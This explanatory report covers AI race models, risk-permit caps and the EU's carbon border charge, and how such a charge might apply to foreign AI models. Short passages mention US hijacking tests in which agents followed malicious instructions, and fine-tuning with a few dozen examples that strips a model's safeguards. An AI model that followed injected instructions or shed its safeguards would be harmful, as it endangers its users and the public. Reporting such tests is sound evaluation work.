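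The United States and China arguably fit the first description better, since they are hostile enough to restrict each other's technology and Chinese developers are not far behind. That would make a closer race safer. But anyone can test the models they release, which makes a small gap more dangerous in the theoretical model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Companies keep their most advanced models secret, so neither description of what rivals know fits perfectly. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether narrowing the gap would make x positive or negative.

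An experiment gives some support to the idea that developers who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback. People who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. They were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

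The second result suggests that a careful leader might make its rival more careful, which would favor a cap. However, Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a global catastrophe would hurt others too.

A cap might also change the number of competing developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. If one large American developer lost business to several smaller foreign ones, total risk could rise even if each was as conscientious as the American company.

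### Would a rival carry on regardless?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American developers supported the idea. A common objection is that if one side doesn't build advanced AI, the other will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this objection and then disputes it.

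Taken literally, this objection implies no leakage. If China's developers would impose 300 units of risk with or without an American cap, then a cut of 400 units at home lowers the world's total by the full 400. To show that a cap is useless or harmful, a critic has to argue that China's developers would impose more risk because of it.

Many critics' underlying concern is which country leads in AI. Anthropic, for instance, argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. A permit system counts the probability of catastrophe, so it would miss most of the harm from an authoritarian country gaining power. A lead can also reduce the risk of catastrophe if the leader uses it well, for example by repairing software flaws before attackers have models that can find them. Losing that protection would be a drawback of the cap, and neither of the race models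 above includes it.

But a country can protect its lead without leaving its own developers uncapped. Anthropic's argument focuses mainly on computing power, where democracies are well ahead, and on not helping China catch up. The United States could keep its chip controls and defences against distillation while capping risk at home. Abiri adds that moving fast can harm a country's own security, because the dangerous capabilities it develops soon reach its adversaries.

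A rival may also have its own reasons to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because each company would lose too much in a disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

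In the equilibrium where the companies hold back, the follower still races until it catches up with the leader, so the objection is right that a rival would keep going for a while. But in this model only the more advanced company creates risk, so the follower adds none by catching up. It would add risk only if it then passed the leader.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes companies that would stop if, and only if, their rivals stopped. When they can't observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first. A cap might help end this deadlock, because a law is a more credible promise than a company's statement. But the cap would need to be strict enough for a rival to regard it as a real stop, and a permit system that only made development more expensive might not be.

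Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Both companies in their model know how likely a disaster is, but in practice Chinese leaders could judge the risk to be low and keep racing even if Americans were convinced it was high. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest capabilities for longer, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. China would learn a good deal about American developers from an American permit system, while the United States would still have to guess what Chinese laboratories had not yet released.

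## How does the EU's carbon border charge work, and how much leakage does it stop?

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), the first charge of its kind, now charges importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories release in making steel, cement and a few other goods. Models suggest it could prevent about a quarter of the emissions that would otherwise leak from European steel and aluminium. It does far less to reduce leakage from European manufacturing as a whole, because it covers few products and doesn't help European firms that lose sales abroad.

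There is almost no measured evidence yet of how much leakage the charge stops. It applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but importers can't start paying it until February 2027.

### The free allowances that CBAM replaces

Until now the EU has protected heavy industry mainly by giving it free emissions allowances. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* that a steel mill's free allowances depend on its past production and on a benchmark, the emissions of a plant cleaner than about 90% of its peers.

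Suppose a mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and gets 1.5 free allowances. If an allowance costs €75, the mill pays €37.50 per tonne of steel instead of €150. If moving abroad would add €100 a tonne in other costs, the mill would move under the full carbon price but stay with the free allowances.

The mill still has a reason to cut emissions, since each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids saves it €75. But its future allowances depend on how much it produces, so it tries to keep output up and prices down. Its customers therefore have much less reason to change, and a builder who might have switched to timber keeps buying steel.

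Free allocation also costs governments a lot of revenue. Clausing and colleagues estimate that it lowers the effective carbon price for European steel and aluminium plants from about $100 a tonne to about $25. In their model, ending free allocation costs these producers $17 billion a year.

The EU plans to end free allowances by 2035 in the industries that CBAM covers. As European firms receive fewer of them, importers will pay more. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the phase-out will probably also raise the carbon price, because more firms will have to buy allowances at auction.

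### One shipment of steel

Suppose a German company imported 1,000 tonnes of steel from a Turkish mill in early 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) requires the company to have authorisation to import steel. National authorities grant this to firms that are financially sound and have no record of serious customs or tax offences. Companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, a threshold the EU chose so that exempt goods would account for no more than 1% of the emissions.

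The importer next needs a figure for the emissions. The Turkish mill can calculate them by the EU's method and have an accredited verifier check the result. For steel, the figure covers emissions from production but not from generating the electricity the mill buys.

If the mill doesn't supply verified data, the importer has to use a default value. A default equal to the Turkish average would benefit every mill dirtier than average, so the Commission adds a mark-up, which it is phasing in, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules and proposes downstream extension*. The EU doesn't need the power to inspect foreign mills, because the European customers of a mill that keeps verifiers out will probably pay more.

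The importer must then surrender one certificate for each tonne of emissions that remains after two deductions. In this example, making each tonne of the Turkish steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and European mills still receive 1.2 free allowances per tonne of steel.

| | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Emissions from making 1,000 tonnes of steel | 2,000 |
| Adjustment for European mills' free allowances | −1,200 |
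| Deduction for €7,500 paid under Turkey's carbon market | −100 |
| Certificates to surrender | 700 |

A certificate for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026 costs €75.36, the average price of an EU ETS allowance in that quarter. At roughly €75 each, the 700 certificates cost €52,500, or €52.50 per tonne of steel. Without free allocation, the importer would need 1,900 certificates and pay €142.50 per tonne. The steel sells for around $1,000 per tonne.

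EU member states will start selling certificates on 1 February 2027, and the importer must declare the emissions embedded in its 2026 imports and surrender certificates to cover them by 30 September. For goods imported from 2027, the certificate price will follow the weekly average price of EU ETS allowances. Importers will also have to hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions embedded in their imports so far that year. The certificates are priced to match EU ETS allowances but don't come out of the capped pool.

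The Turkish deduction follows rules that the Commission set in November 2026, in Implementing Regulation 2026/2498. Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that the recognised carbon markets include those of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Only money that a producer has actually paid counts. If the Turkish mill needed 2,000 Turkish allowances, received 1,500 free and bought the other 500 at €15 each, the importer can deduct €7,500, or 100 certificates' worth. An independent certifier has to confirm the payment. An importer that uses default emissions can deduct only a default carbon price published by the Commission.

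A foreign government can't get around this by pricing carbon only on goods bound for the EU, because the EU recognises a carbon price only if it also applies to goods sold at home. But a government that imposes a general carbon price keeps money its exporters would otherwise pay to the EU.

### Steel inside other products

CBAM started with basic materials, which left a gap further down the supply chain. Suppose a German company uses a tonne of steel to make a batch of warehouse shelving. At the full carbon price, its steel costs about €150 more, whether it comes from Germany or Turkey. A Turkish competitor can buy Turkish steel without the charge, make the shelving in Turkey and ship it to Germany. If the German company loses the order, the steel still gets made, but in Turkey, where it faces almost no carbon price.

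On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to bring 417 such products under CBAM from 1 January 2028. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product qualifies if:

- carbon makes up at least 5% of its total cost,
- imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and
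- making it releases at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

On average, steel and aluminium make up almost 80% of the chosen products. The value of imports under CBAM would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

The Commission will review the list annually from 2028, according to Silva (2026), *EU reaches long-awaited deal on CBAM extension to downstream goods*. AtmoGreen Studio's *CBAM* reports that from July 2028, companies that sell covered goods directly to Europeans from abroad will also have to surrender certificates, however small the order.

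The deal also contains an emergency brake. According to an industry analyst quoted in Silva (2026), *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, the EU could suspend the charge on a product if its price stayed 62% above the five-year average import price for six months. It could do so for at most one year in ten. The member states and the Parliament have yet to adopt the deal formally, and the full text is not yet public.

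A longer list of covered products is harder to administer. A tractor contains parts from many suppliers, and its importer needs emissions data from all of them. Before the deal, makers of farm machinery and cars warned that importers without good data would have to use default values, which might overstate emissions. Some products left off the list will still contain steel, however long it becomes.

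### What happens to the metals trade

Clausing and colleagues used data on more than 1,000 steel and aluminium plants around the world to model how much each plant would produce and where it would sell its output. They simulated a carbon price of $100 a tonne in the EU, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein, with no carbon price anywhere else.

Without a border charge, European plants produce less and the world price of the metals rises by 0.41%, so plants elsewhere produce more. With the charge, high-emission foreign plants sell to other countries instead of Europe. Prices rise by 1.22% in Europe but only 0.33% elsewhere, so foreign plants have less reason to expand.

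| Change in emissions (million tonnes) | No border charge | Border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −24.81 | −24.03 |
| China | +4.85 | +3.34 |
| Rest of the world | +2.84 | +2.23 |
| World | −17.12 | −18.45 |
| Leakage rate, calculated from these figures | 31% | 23% |

The border charge reduces the rise in emissions abroad by 28%. European emissions are slightly higher with it than without it because European plants keep more of their business, but the plants pay for those emissions. Global emissions fall by an extra 1.33 million tonnes.

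Most of the leakage remains because Europe accounts for less than a tenth of world production and consumption of these metals. A foreign plant that loses European customers can usually find others. The charge also reduces European producers' losses by only 4%.

These figures compare a border charge with no protection, but CBAM is replacing free allocation. In the same model, CBAM makes up for only about $1 billion of the $17 billion that producers lose when their free allowances end. The change makes European industry pay for far more of its carbon, which should lower emissions at home. But CBAM could easily stop less leakage than free allocation did, and the model's main results don't show whether it does.

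### Reshuffling

Foreign companies can reshuffle under CBAM, much as companies could in California's electricity market, by sending their cleanest output to Europe and the rest elsewhere. A steelmaker might have two mills abroad that each make a million tonnes of steel a year. One uses a blast furnace and emits 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, while the other melts scrap in an electric furnace and emits 0.9. These emission rates are the averages in Clausing and colleagues' data.

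Suppose the company sells a million tonnes a year to Europe, half from each mill. Making that steel emits 1.65 million tonnes, and at €75 a tonne its importers would pay about €124 million once free allocation has ended. If the company supplies Europe entirely from the electric mill instead, the emissions fall to 0.9 million tonnes and the charge to about €68 million. The blast-furnace steel goes to other countries, and the two mills together still emit 3.3 million tonnes. The fall in emissions would be even bigger under CBAM's calculation, which leaves out emissions from the electricity that an electric mill uses.

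There is plenty of room for this in steel. Electric furnaces make about 30% of the world's steel, around three times as much as Europe uses, according to *Environmental Ambition and Economic Protectionism* (Park, Rausch and Karplus, 2026). The main limit is that steel from scrap is often not good enough for the most demanding uses.

The December deal strengthens the Commission's powers against reshuffling, but it is unclear how the Commission would use them, since CBAM itself encourages companies to send their cleanest steel to the customers who pay most for it.

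One solution is to charge every mill in a country for that country's average emissions. The steelmaker in the example would then pay the same charge on steel from either mill, so it would gain nothing by switching them. Clausing and colleagues found that this cuts global emissions as effectively as charging each plant for its own emissions. Country averages target emissions less precisely, but they also reduce reshuffling, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

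CBAM's default values may not work as well as the simulated charge, because in the simulation every plant has to pay the average. Under CBAM, clean mills can report their actual emissions while dirty ones use the default, so companies can still reshuffle unless the mark-up is high.

A charge based on averages also gives a mill no reward for becoming cleaner. This could matter more in the long run, as companies replace old plants. Clausing and colleagues simulated a future in which demand and capacity are 50% higher. If the carbon price led companies to make the new plants 10% cleaner, Europe's policy would cut global emissions by 40% more. They assumed the 10% figure for illustration, so the result doesn't show that CBAM would make plants that much cleaner.

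### Charging only for the excess

Some American politicians favour a different kind of border charge. A 2025 bill, the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, would charge importers according to how much their goods' pollution differs from a baseline. For example, an importer might pay only for emissions above a benchmark of 1.5 tonnes per tonne of steel. If making a tonne of steel emitted 2 tonnes, the importer would pay €37.50 at CBAM's current price for the half tonne above the benchmark, rather than €150 for the full 2 tonnes. Importers would pay nothing for steel at or below the benchmark.

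Park and colleagues compared the two designs using a model of about 300 steel mills in 48 countries. In both cases, the EU has its own carbon price and cuts its steel emissions by 30%.

| | Charge on all emissions | Charge above a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 16% | 36% |
| Fall in world steel emissions | 1.34% | 1.02% |

The benchmark design also makes the EU's economic losses about 55% larger, partly because the government collects less revenue. Companies that use steel benefit from lower prices, but European steelmakers face stronger competition from imports.

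Much of the extra leakage comes through pig iron, the raw iron that mills turn into steel. Emissions from making it vary little between plants. If every plant emits 1.6 tonnes per tonne of iron and the benchmark is 1.5, an importer pays for only a tenth of a tonne of emissions, or €7.50, per tonne of iron. A European steelmaker that makes its own iron pays €120 in carbon costs for the same amount. The steelmaker can close its blast furnace, import the iron and finish the steel at home, which sharply cuts its emissions but raises those of a foreign ironmaker. In Park and colleagues' model, the EU imports more than twice as much pig iron under a benchmark as under a charge on all emissions.

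CBAM currently gives importers a similar discount, but that discount matches the free allowances European mills receive, so it shouldn't give imports the advantage they have under the benchmark design.

### Lost export sales

CBAM protects European producers only in their home market. A German mill that sells steel to Egypt pays for its carbon, but a Turkish mill competing for the same order may pay almost nothing, and Egypt has no border charge to make up the difference. Free allowances helped the German mill wherever it sold its steel, so EU exporters will become more exposed to this competition as the EU withdraws the allowances.

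This may be the largest source of leakage. *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* (Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues, 2024) models a rise in the EU's carbon price from $15 to $105 a tonne across 131 manufacturing sectors. In the average sector, EU imports rose by 11% and exports fell by 9.4%. The researchers then added different border measures to the model.

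| Border measure | Fall in global emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| CBAM on its original products | 0.87% |
| Tariff that returns imports to their previous level | 0.97% |
| The same tariff, plus export subsidies | 1.28% |
| Charge on the carbon in all imports | 1.43% |

CBAM makes almost no difference here because it covers so few products. The simulation predates the December 2026 deal, which should help somewhat.

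Campolmi and colleagues propose the tariff in the third row. For each product, the EU would estimate how much its carbon price had increased imports, then set a tariff just high enough to reverse the increase. The EU would not need to know how much foreign factories emit. The tariffs would average only 1.3%.

Stopping the extra imports increases the global reduction by 0.12 percentage points. Adding export subsidies, which average 3.7%, increases it by another 0.31 points. So in this model, nearly three-quarters of the benefit of stopping leakage comes from protecting exports.

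The charge on all imports does even better because foreign producers pay for all the carbon in what they sell to Europe, including emissions the EU's policy didn't cause. This goes beyond stopping leakage and would impose large losses on many of the EU's trading partners.

No relief for exporters appears in published accounts of the December deal. The Commission has proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund for energy-intensive industries at risk of leakage as free allocation ends, according to EY (2025). Exporters might benefit, but they need help that matches their carbon costs for as long as their foreign rivals avoid those costs.

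### How much of the problem a border charge removes

In the steel and aluminium model, a border charge lowers the leakage rate by 8 percentage points, from 31% to 23%. The earlier review of modelling studies found a similar average effect, about 9 points, for border adjustments and output subsidies. A full charge on imports therefore probably stops between a quarter and a third of leakage in the industries it covers, and much less across the whole economy if it covers only a few products.

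Even these estimates could be too high. The steel and aluminium model assumes nobody cheats. It covers only those two metals, so it misses leakage through goods made from them. It also leaves out the effect of cheaper fuel on other countries, which a charge on imported steel can do little about.

Persuading another large producer to join the cap would achieve far more. Clausing and colleagues also simulated a joint $100 carbon price in Europe and China. Even with no border charge, the leakage rate implied by their figures falls to about 10%, and global emissions fall by 340 million tonnes, about 20 times as much as when Europe acts alone. Adding a border charge lowers leakage to 8%, but global emissions fall slightly less, by 333 million tonnes, because higher prices lead plants in the two markets to produce more.

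A border charge can make joining more attractive to China, because its exporters pay the charge in Europe if it stays out, and it can protect its producers with its own border charge if it joins. In the model, these effects reduce China's cost of joining from $19.69 billion to $18.22 billion. That 7% saving is unlikely on its own to change China's decision, although the Chinese government might also value the lower emissions.

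Some signs suggest that CBAM has encouraged other countries to price carbon. In March 2025 China announced that its national carbon market would expand to cover steel, aluminium and cement, all of which CBAM charges for, and other governments have cited CBAM as a reason to adopt or consider carbon prices. China's scheme is much weaker than a $100 carbon price, and it might have expanded without CBAM.

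## How could a border charge be applied to AI models?

A country with a risk permit cap could require foreign developers to surrender permits for the models they sell there, much as the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) makes importers pay for carbon. Most of the procedure used for steel imports would also work for AI models. Deciding how many permits a foreign developer owes would be harder, because the risk from a model depends very little on how much of it the country buys. Charging for the whole risk would drive out developers that earn little in the country, while charging in proportion to sales would leave most of the risk unpriced.

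No country has tried this. The closest precedents are CBAM, the EU's AI Act and proposals to tax the use of AI.

### What counts as an import

A border charge is harder to apply to AI models than to steel, which a customs officer can weigh, because a request to a foreign model crosses the border as a few kilobytes of text. Trade law helps little because, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), American export rules had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of US software services as an export before the Fable 5 ban.

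The AI Act avoids this problem by basing its rules on whether a developer has placed its model on the EU market. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) counts a model as placed on the market if customers download it or reach it through a programming interface, cloud service, website or app. It also counts internal use if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A capping country could borrow this list.

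A border charge is easiest to apply to a paid service, because the developer knows where its customers are from billing them and has income that the government can reach. Foreign developers must already appoint a representative in the EU before they place most models on its market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A capping country could make such a representative responsible for surrendering the permits.

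Open-weight models are harder to charge, because the company that publishes the model is often not the one that earns money from it. Suppose ten American hosting companies sell access to a Chinese open-weight model with a risk of 50 units. The Commission would hold the developer responsible, but a developer with no income in the country could ignore the demand. If each host owed 50 permits, they would surrender 500 in total for a single model. The hosts could instead split the 50 permits in proportion to the traffic each one handles.

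Companies that download the model and run it themselves would still pay nothing. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use that cloud companies would help to collect, and that tax has the same gap. The border charge would give the developer a reason to be more careful only if the developer sold something else in the country, such as cloud services, and the government could make it pay for the 50 units as a condition of those sales.

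A model can also enter a country as part of a product. Suppose an Indian company builds accounting software on a Chinese model and sells it in Europe. The model then counts as being on the EU market, and its developer is responsible for it. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the software company is responsible instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU, which might include an overseas call centre.

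Under a permit cap, this rule could leave the software company owing 50 permits, more than it could afford. It would probably switch to a model whose developer already held permits, which is what the government would want.

Weisbach and Kortum, in *Climate Change Policy in the International Context* (2023), consider it infeasible to set accurate carbon charges on complex goods such as cars. Accurate charges are easier to set for AI. If permits cover whole models, the government needs to know only which models a product uses, not how much it uses them. But a company could name one model and secretly run another, which Irwin and colleagues also worry about.

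The government would also have to decide when an adapted model becomes a new one. The Commission's rough test is whether the adaptation took more than a third of the computation that trained the original. This would be a poor test for risk permits, since a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards.

### Assessing a model whose developer won't cooperate

A foreign developer could let assessors inspect its model and its security, as a foreign steel mill lets a verifier check its emissions. If the developer refuses, assessors can still use the model as ordinary customers, and they can run an open-weight model on their own computers. In the US government's hijacking tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as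 Washington Weighs New Controls*.

Tests like these can't show how well a company guards its models against theft, or whether it has a more dangerous model it hasn't released. If 20 of a model's 50 units come from misuse, which outsiders can partly test for, and the other 30 come from theft and loss of control, which they can't, the government would need a default value only for those 30.

CBAM's default is a national average plus a mark-up. A plain average would work badly for AI. Suppose three foreign developers impose 20, 50 and 80 units of risk, and the default is their average of 50. The safest developer admits assessors and pays for 20 units, while the most dangerous keeps them out and pays for 50 units instead of 80. If the government raises the default to 65, the average of the two that haven't cooperated, the developer with 50 units admits assessors too. That leaves only the most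 dangerous developer, for which the right default is 80. A government that wants cooperation should therefore start near the top of the plausible range.

Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can submit evidence to the contrary, but its duties continue while the Commission considers that evidence. A country with a cap could similarly presume that any model above some threshold imposes 80 units, and let the developer submit evidence for a lower number.

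Permit assessors would have to count a model's safeguards, because one purpose of the charge is to give developers a reason to install them. The Commission, by contrast, doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to stop classifying a model as a systemic risk.

If permits cost $10 million each, a developer with a true risk of 50 units would save $300 million a year by admitting assessors instead of accepting a default of 80 units. That saving might outweigh its worries about trade secrets. But its government could forbid it from cooperating, and the default would then act as a tariff on that country's models, however safe they were.

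Irwin and colleagues propose a similar fallback for their tax. If auditors can't confirm how many tokens a company has processed, it pays a standard rate based on average use. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to audit token counts from outside or to set the standard rates. A model's probability of causing a catastrophe would be much harder to check than a token count.

### Charging for the whole model or a share of it

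Suppose assessors put a foreign model's risk at 50 units, and the capping country accounts for 20% of the model's worldwide sales. Permits cost $10 million each, more than in the earlier example, as they might under a tighter cap. The table shows the effect on two developers, each with such a model. One earns $2 billion a year in the capping country after the cost of serving customers there, and the other earns $300 million.

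| Basis of the charge | Permits owed | Annual charge | Developer earning $2 billion | Developer earning $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 50 | $500 million | Stays | Leaves |
| Share of sales (20%) | 10 | $100 million | Stays | Stays |
| Whole model, less 30 units surrendered at home | 20 | $200 million | Stays | Stays |

The smaller developer's model still exists after the developer leaves. Suppose 45 of the model's 50 units of risk come from dangers that don't depend on sales, such as theft or loss of control, and the other 5 are proportional to use. If the developer loses a fifth of its customers, the model's risk falls by only one unit, to 49. The developer would also have less money for its next model, which might reduce risk later.

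The capping country would lose a useful product. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the danger that overly strict rules in Britain might deny people the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risk.

Charging by share of sales keeps the developer in the market but leaves four fifths of the model's risk unpriced, which weakens the developer's incentive to make the model safer. Suppose a safeguard would cut the model's risk by 20 units and cost $100 million a year. The safeguard would be worth buying under the full charge because it would save the developer $200 million in permits. Under the share-based charge, the developer would save only $40 million and would probably not buy it.

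The share-based charge would also be unfair to domestic developers and would encourage the leakage it was meant to prevent. A domestic developer with the same 50 units would pay $500 million, so it could save $400 million a year by becoming a foreign company.

This choice doesn't arise with steel, because emissions, unlike a model's risk, grow in proportion to sales. If a mill sends a fifth of its output to Europe, Europe can charge for a fifth of the mill's emissions. A charge that grows with use also suits Irwin and colleagues' purpose, because they are worried about losses of jobs and tax revenue, and those losses should grow as companies use more AI.

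A charge for the whole model seems better where developers would pay it rather than leave the market, but that requires a large market. If the capping country accounted for 2% of worldwide sales instead of 20%, the larger developer would earn about $200 million there and would leave too. A small country would have to charge by share of sales, which would work well only if many others did the same. If countries with 80% of worldwide sales all charged $10 million a unit this way, the developer would save $8 million for each unit it cut.

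### Credit for permits surrendered abroad

In the last row of the table, the developer gets credit for the 30 units it has already covered at home. CBAM instead credits the money paid. If the developer's home permits cost $2 million each, it paid $60 million, so under CBAM's method it would owe $440 million instead of $200 million.

Crediting units makes sense if the foreign permits come from a strict cap, because the developer's 30 units are then permits that another developer would otherwise have used. It would be a mistake if the foreign government issued permits without limit, since a developer could buy 50 of them for almost nothing and owe nothing in the capping country. A money credit prevents this, but it charges some developers again for risk that a good foreign cap already limits.

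Weisbach and Kortum expect that decisions about which countries deserve credit for their carbon policies will be political, because governments mix prices, regulations and subsidies that are hard to convert into a single price. A border charge on AI models would not need to give separate credit for foreign safety regulations that worked, since a safer model would get a lower risk assessment.

Foreign governments would have a reason to charge their own AI developers and keep the money. Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag (2026), in *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution*, propose that American exporters pay a fee on their emissions at home, to keep money in the United States that would otherwise go to the EU. An AI developer would have the same incentive to cut risk whichever government it paid. But the charge would achieve very little if the developer's own government refunded the money in proportion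 to what the developer had paid.

### Bidding under the same cap

The EU sells as many CBAM certificates as importers want, at the price of its domestic allowances. *How to price CBAM permits* (Tamberi and Winters, 2025) proposes that importers and domestic producers bid in the same capped market instead.

When European steelmakers find a cleaner process, they need fewer allowances, so the allowance price falls until they use up the cap. Importers then pay less too, and foreign mills have less reason to limit the emissions from steel they send to Europe. In a combined market, one cap covers emissions from both the steel made and sold in Europe and the steel it imports, so any extra emissions from imports have to displace domestic ones.

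Tamberi and Winters simulated a 10% improvement in European producers' emissions per unit of energy, with exports exempt from the cap. Global emissions fell by 0.045% with separate markets and 0.129% with a combined one. Emissions rose very slightly in the least favourable of 18 runs with separate markets. Tamberi and Winters warn against taking the figures literally, but the combined market led to lower global emissions in nearly every run they considered plausible.

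In the earlier example, the cap limits domestic developers to 600 units of risk and foreign developers impose 400. One foreign model, which accounts for 50 of those 400 units, is on sale in the capping country. If its developer buys permits issued on top of the cap, the models covered by permits impose 650 units. If it has to bid for permits within the cap, domestic developers get only 550 units and must cut their risk by another 50.

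| | Domestic risk | Foreign risk | Risk covered by permits | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits sold on top of the cap | 600 | 400 | 650 | 1,000 |
| One capped market | 550 | 400 | 600 | 950 |
| One capped market, after the foreign model leaves | 600 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

These figures leave out any leakage from the extra domestic cut and assume that the foreign model's risk stays the same. The combined market lowers the world total by 50 units, all from cuts by domestic developers. If the foreign developer then leaves the market, domestic developers can use the 50 permits it gives up. The foreign model still poses the same risk abroad, so the world total returns to 1,000.

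This makes a combined cap less suitable for AI than for steel. Buying foreign steel causes emissions, so a country can reasonably limit the emissions from all the steel it uses. But buying access to a foreign model causes little of the model's risk. People in the capping country face all 400 foreign units whether or not they use the models, so there is no obvious reason to count 50 of them under the cap and ignore the other 350. A government that wanted a world total of 950 could lower the domestic cap to 550.

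Tamberi and Winters's point about prices applies better to AI models. Suppose domestic developers invent a cheap safeguard and the permit price falls from $10 million to $6 million. Foreign developers that buy permits on top of the cap would no longer have a reason to install safeguards that cost $8 million a unit. In a combined market, their demand for permits would help keep the price up.

Members of the European Parliament feared that a combined market would be easier to manipulate. Tamberi and Winters reply that a bigger market is usually harder to manipulate. This is less reassuring for AI because there are so few developers. A rich foreign company could buy 200 permits it didn't need to hold back its rivals. The government could prevent this by letting each developer buy only as many permits as its assessed risk requires.

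### Charging per model, per developer or per country

A charge on each model would encourage reshuffling. Suppose a foreign company has a safer model with a risk of 10 units and a more capable one with a risk of 90. It offers only the safer model in the capping country and pays a charge of $100 million. It sells the other elsewhere or keeps it for its own research, so the total risk is still 100 units.

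Reshuffling is easier with AI than with steel. A steelmaker needs enough clean furnaces to supply its European customers, but one cautious model can serve any number of people if the company has enough computers to run it. The company may also have trained the cautious model on the dangerous one's answers, and it can spend what it earns from the cautious model on making the dangerous one more capable. Weisbach and Kortum describe another trick, in which exporters send goods through a country with a high carbon tax to disguise their origin. An AI company could similarly sell through a subsidiary in a country whose permits earn credit.

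If the company had to hold permits for every model it developed, it would owe $1 billion whichever one it sold. This would prevent reshuffling within the company and treat foreign and domestic developers the same. It would also stop a company from splitting a large project into small pieces to stay below a threshold, which Christoph lists among the likely problems with compute permits.

But more companies would leave the country's market if the charge also covered models they didn't offer there. A company that earned $600 million in the country would pay the $100 million charge on its cautious model, but it would leave rather than pay the $1 billion charge on both its cautious and dangerous models. Assessors would also need information about models that the company had never offered in the country, so the default value would matter more. And the company might move its dangerous model to a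 separate firm, unless the rules covered everything under the same ultimate parent.

Charging by country average looks much less promising for AI than for steel, because there are few AI developers and they differ a lot. In Clausing and colleagues' steel model, country averages worked about as well as plant-by-plant charges. Suppose a country's six developers impose 300 units of risk in total, so each owes 50 permits at $10 million per permit. A developer with only 10 units would pay $500 million, mostly because of the other developers' risk. If it cut its risk by one unit, the average would fall by a sixth of a unit, so it would save about $1.7 million instead of $10 million. A national average is more useful for judging a government's rules, which is closer to certifying a whole country.

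Charging per developer therefore seems best for the largest companies, which have the most to lose by leaving. Smaller ones could pay per model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) names revenue as one way to decide which models to regulate, and a permit system could use it to separate the two groups.

### Should exporters get a rebate?

Like CBAM, an import charge on AI would not help exporters. Suppose a domestic developer imposes 50 units of risk, pays $500 million for permits and makes half its sales in other countries. The charge would not apply to its rivals' sales there, so they may still pay nothing.

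The usual remedy under a carbon tax is to refund the tax exporters have paid. Weisbach and Kortum explain that an import charge and an export rebate together turn a tax on production into a tax on consumption. Steel sold in Germany is then taxed wherever it was made, while steel sold in Egypt is untaxed even if it was made in Germany. This removes the incentive to move production abroad.

For AI, a rebate would weaken the cap because the same model serves customers at home and in Brazil, and its theft would endanger people at home too. If the government exempted exports, the developer would surrender only 25 permits for its 50 units of risk. If every domestic developer made half its sales abroad, 600 permits would cover 1,200 units of risk. That is more than the 1,000 units they imposed before the cap, so they would not have to cut anything.

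A cash refund would keep total domestic risk at 600 units, but it would have other drawbacks. Tamberi and Winters point out that exporters who get all their permit costs back have no incentive to cut emissions, so all the cuts have to come from goods sold at home. If those goods account for 80% of emissions, cutting the total by 10% requires a 12.5% cut in their emissions.

An AI developer can't easily make only its domestic sales safer. If a rebate on exports returned half its permit costs, it would pay for safeguards that cost up to $5 million a unit instead of $10 million. The permit price would have to double to produce the same cuts in risk. The average exporter would then be no better off, and costs would shift from developers selling mostly abroad to those selling mostly at home.

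Refunds also depend on knowing where the customers are. Distributors handle between a third and a half of Britain's exports of iron and steel products, which makes it harder for producers to show what they have exported. AI developers that sell through foreign cloud companies would have a similar problem.

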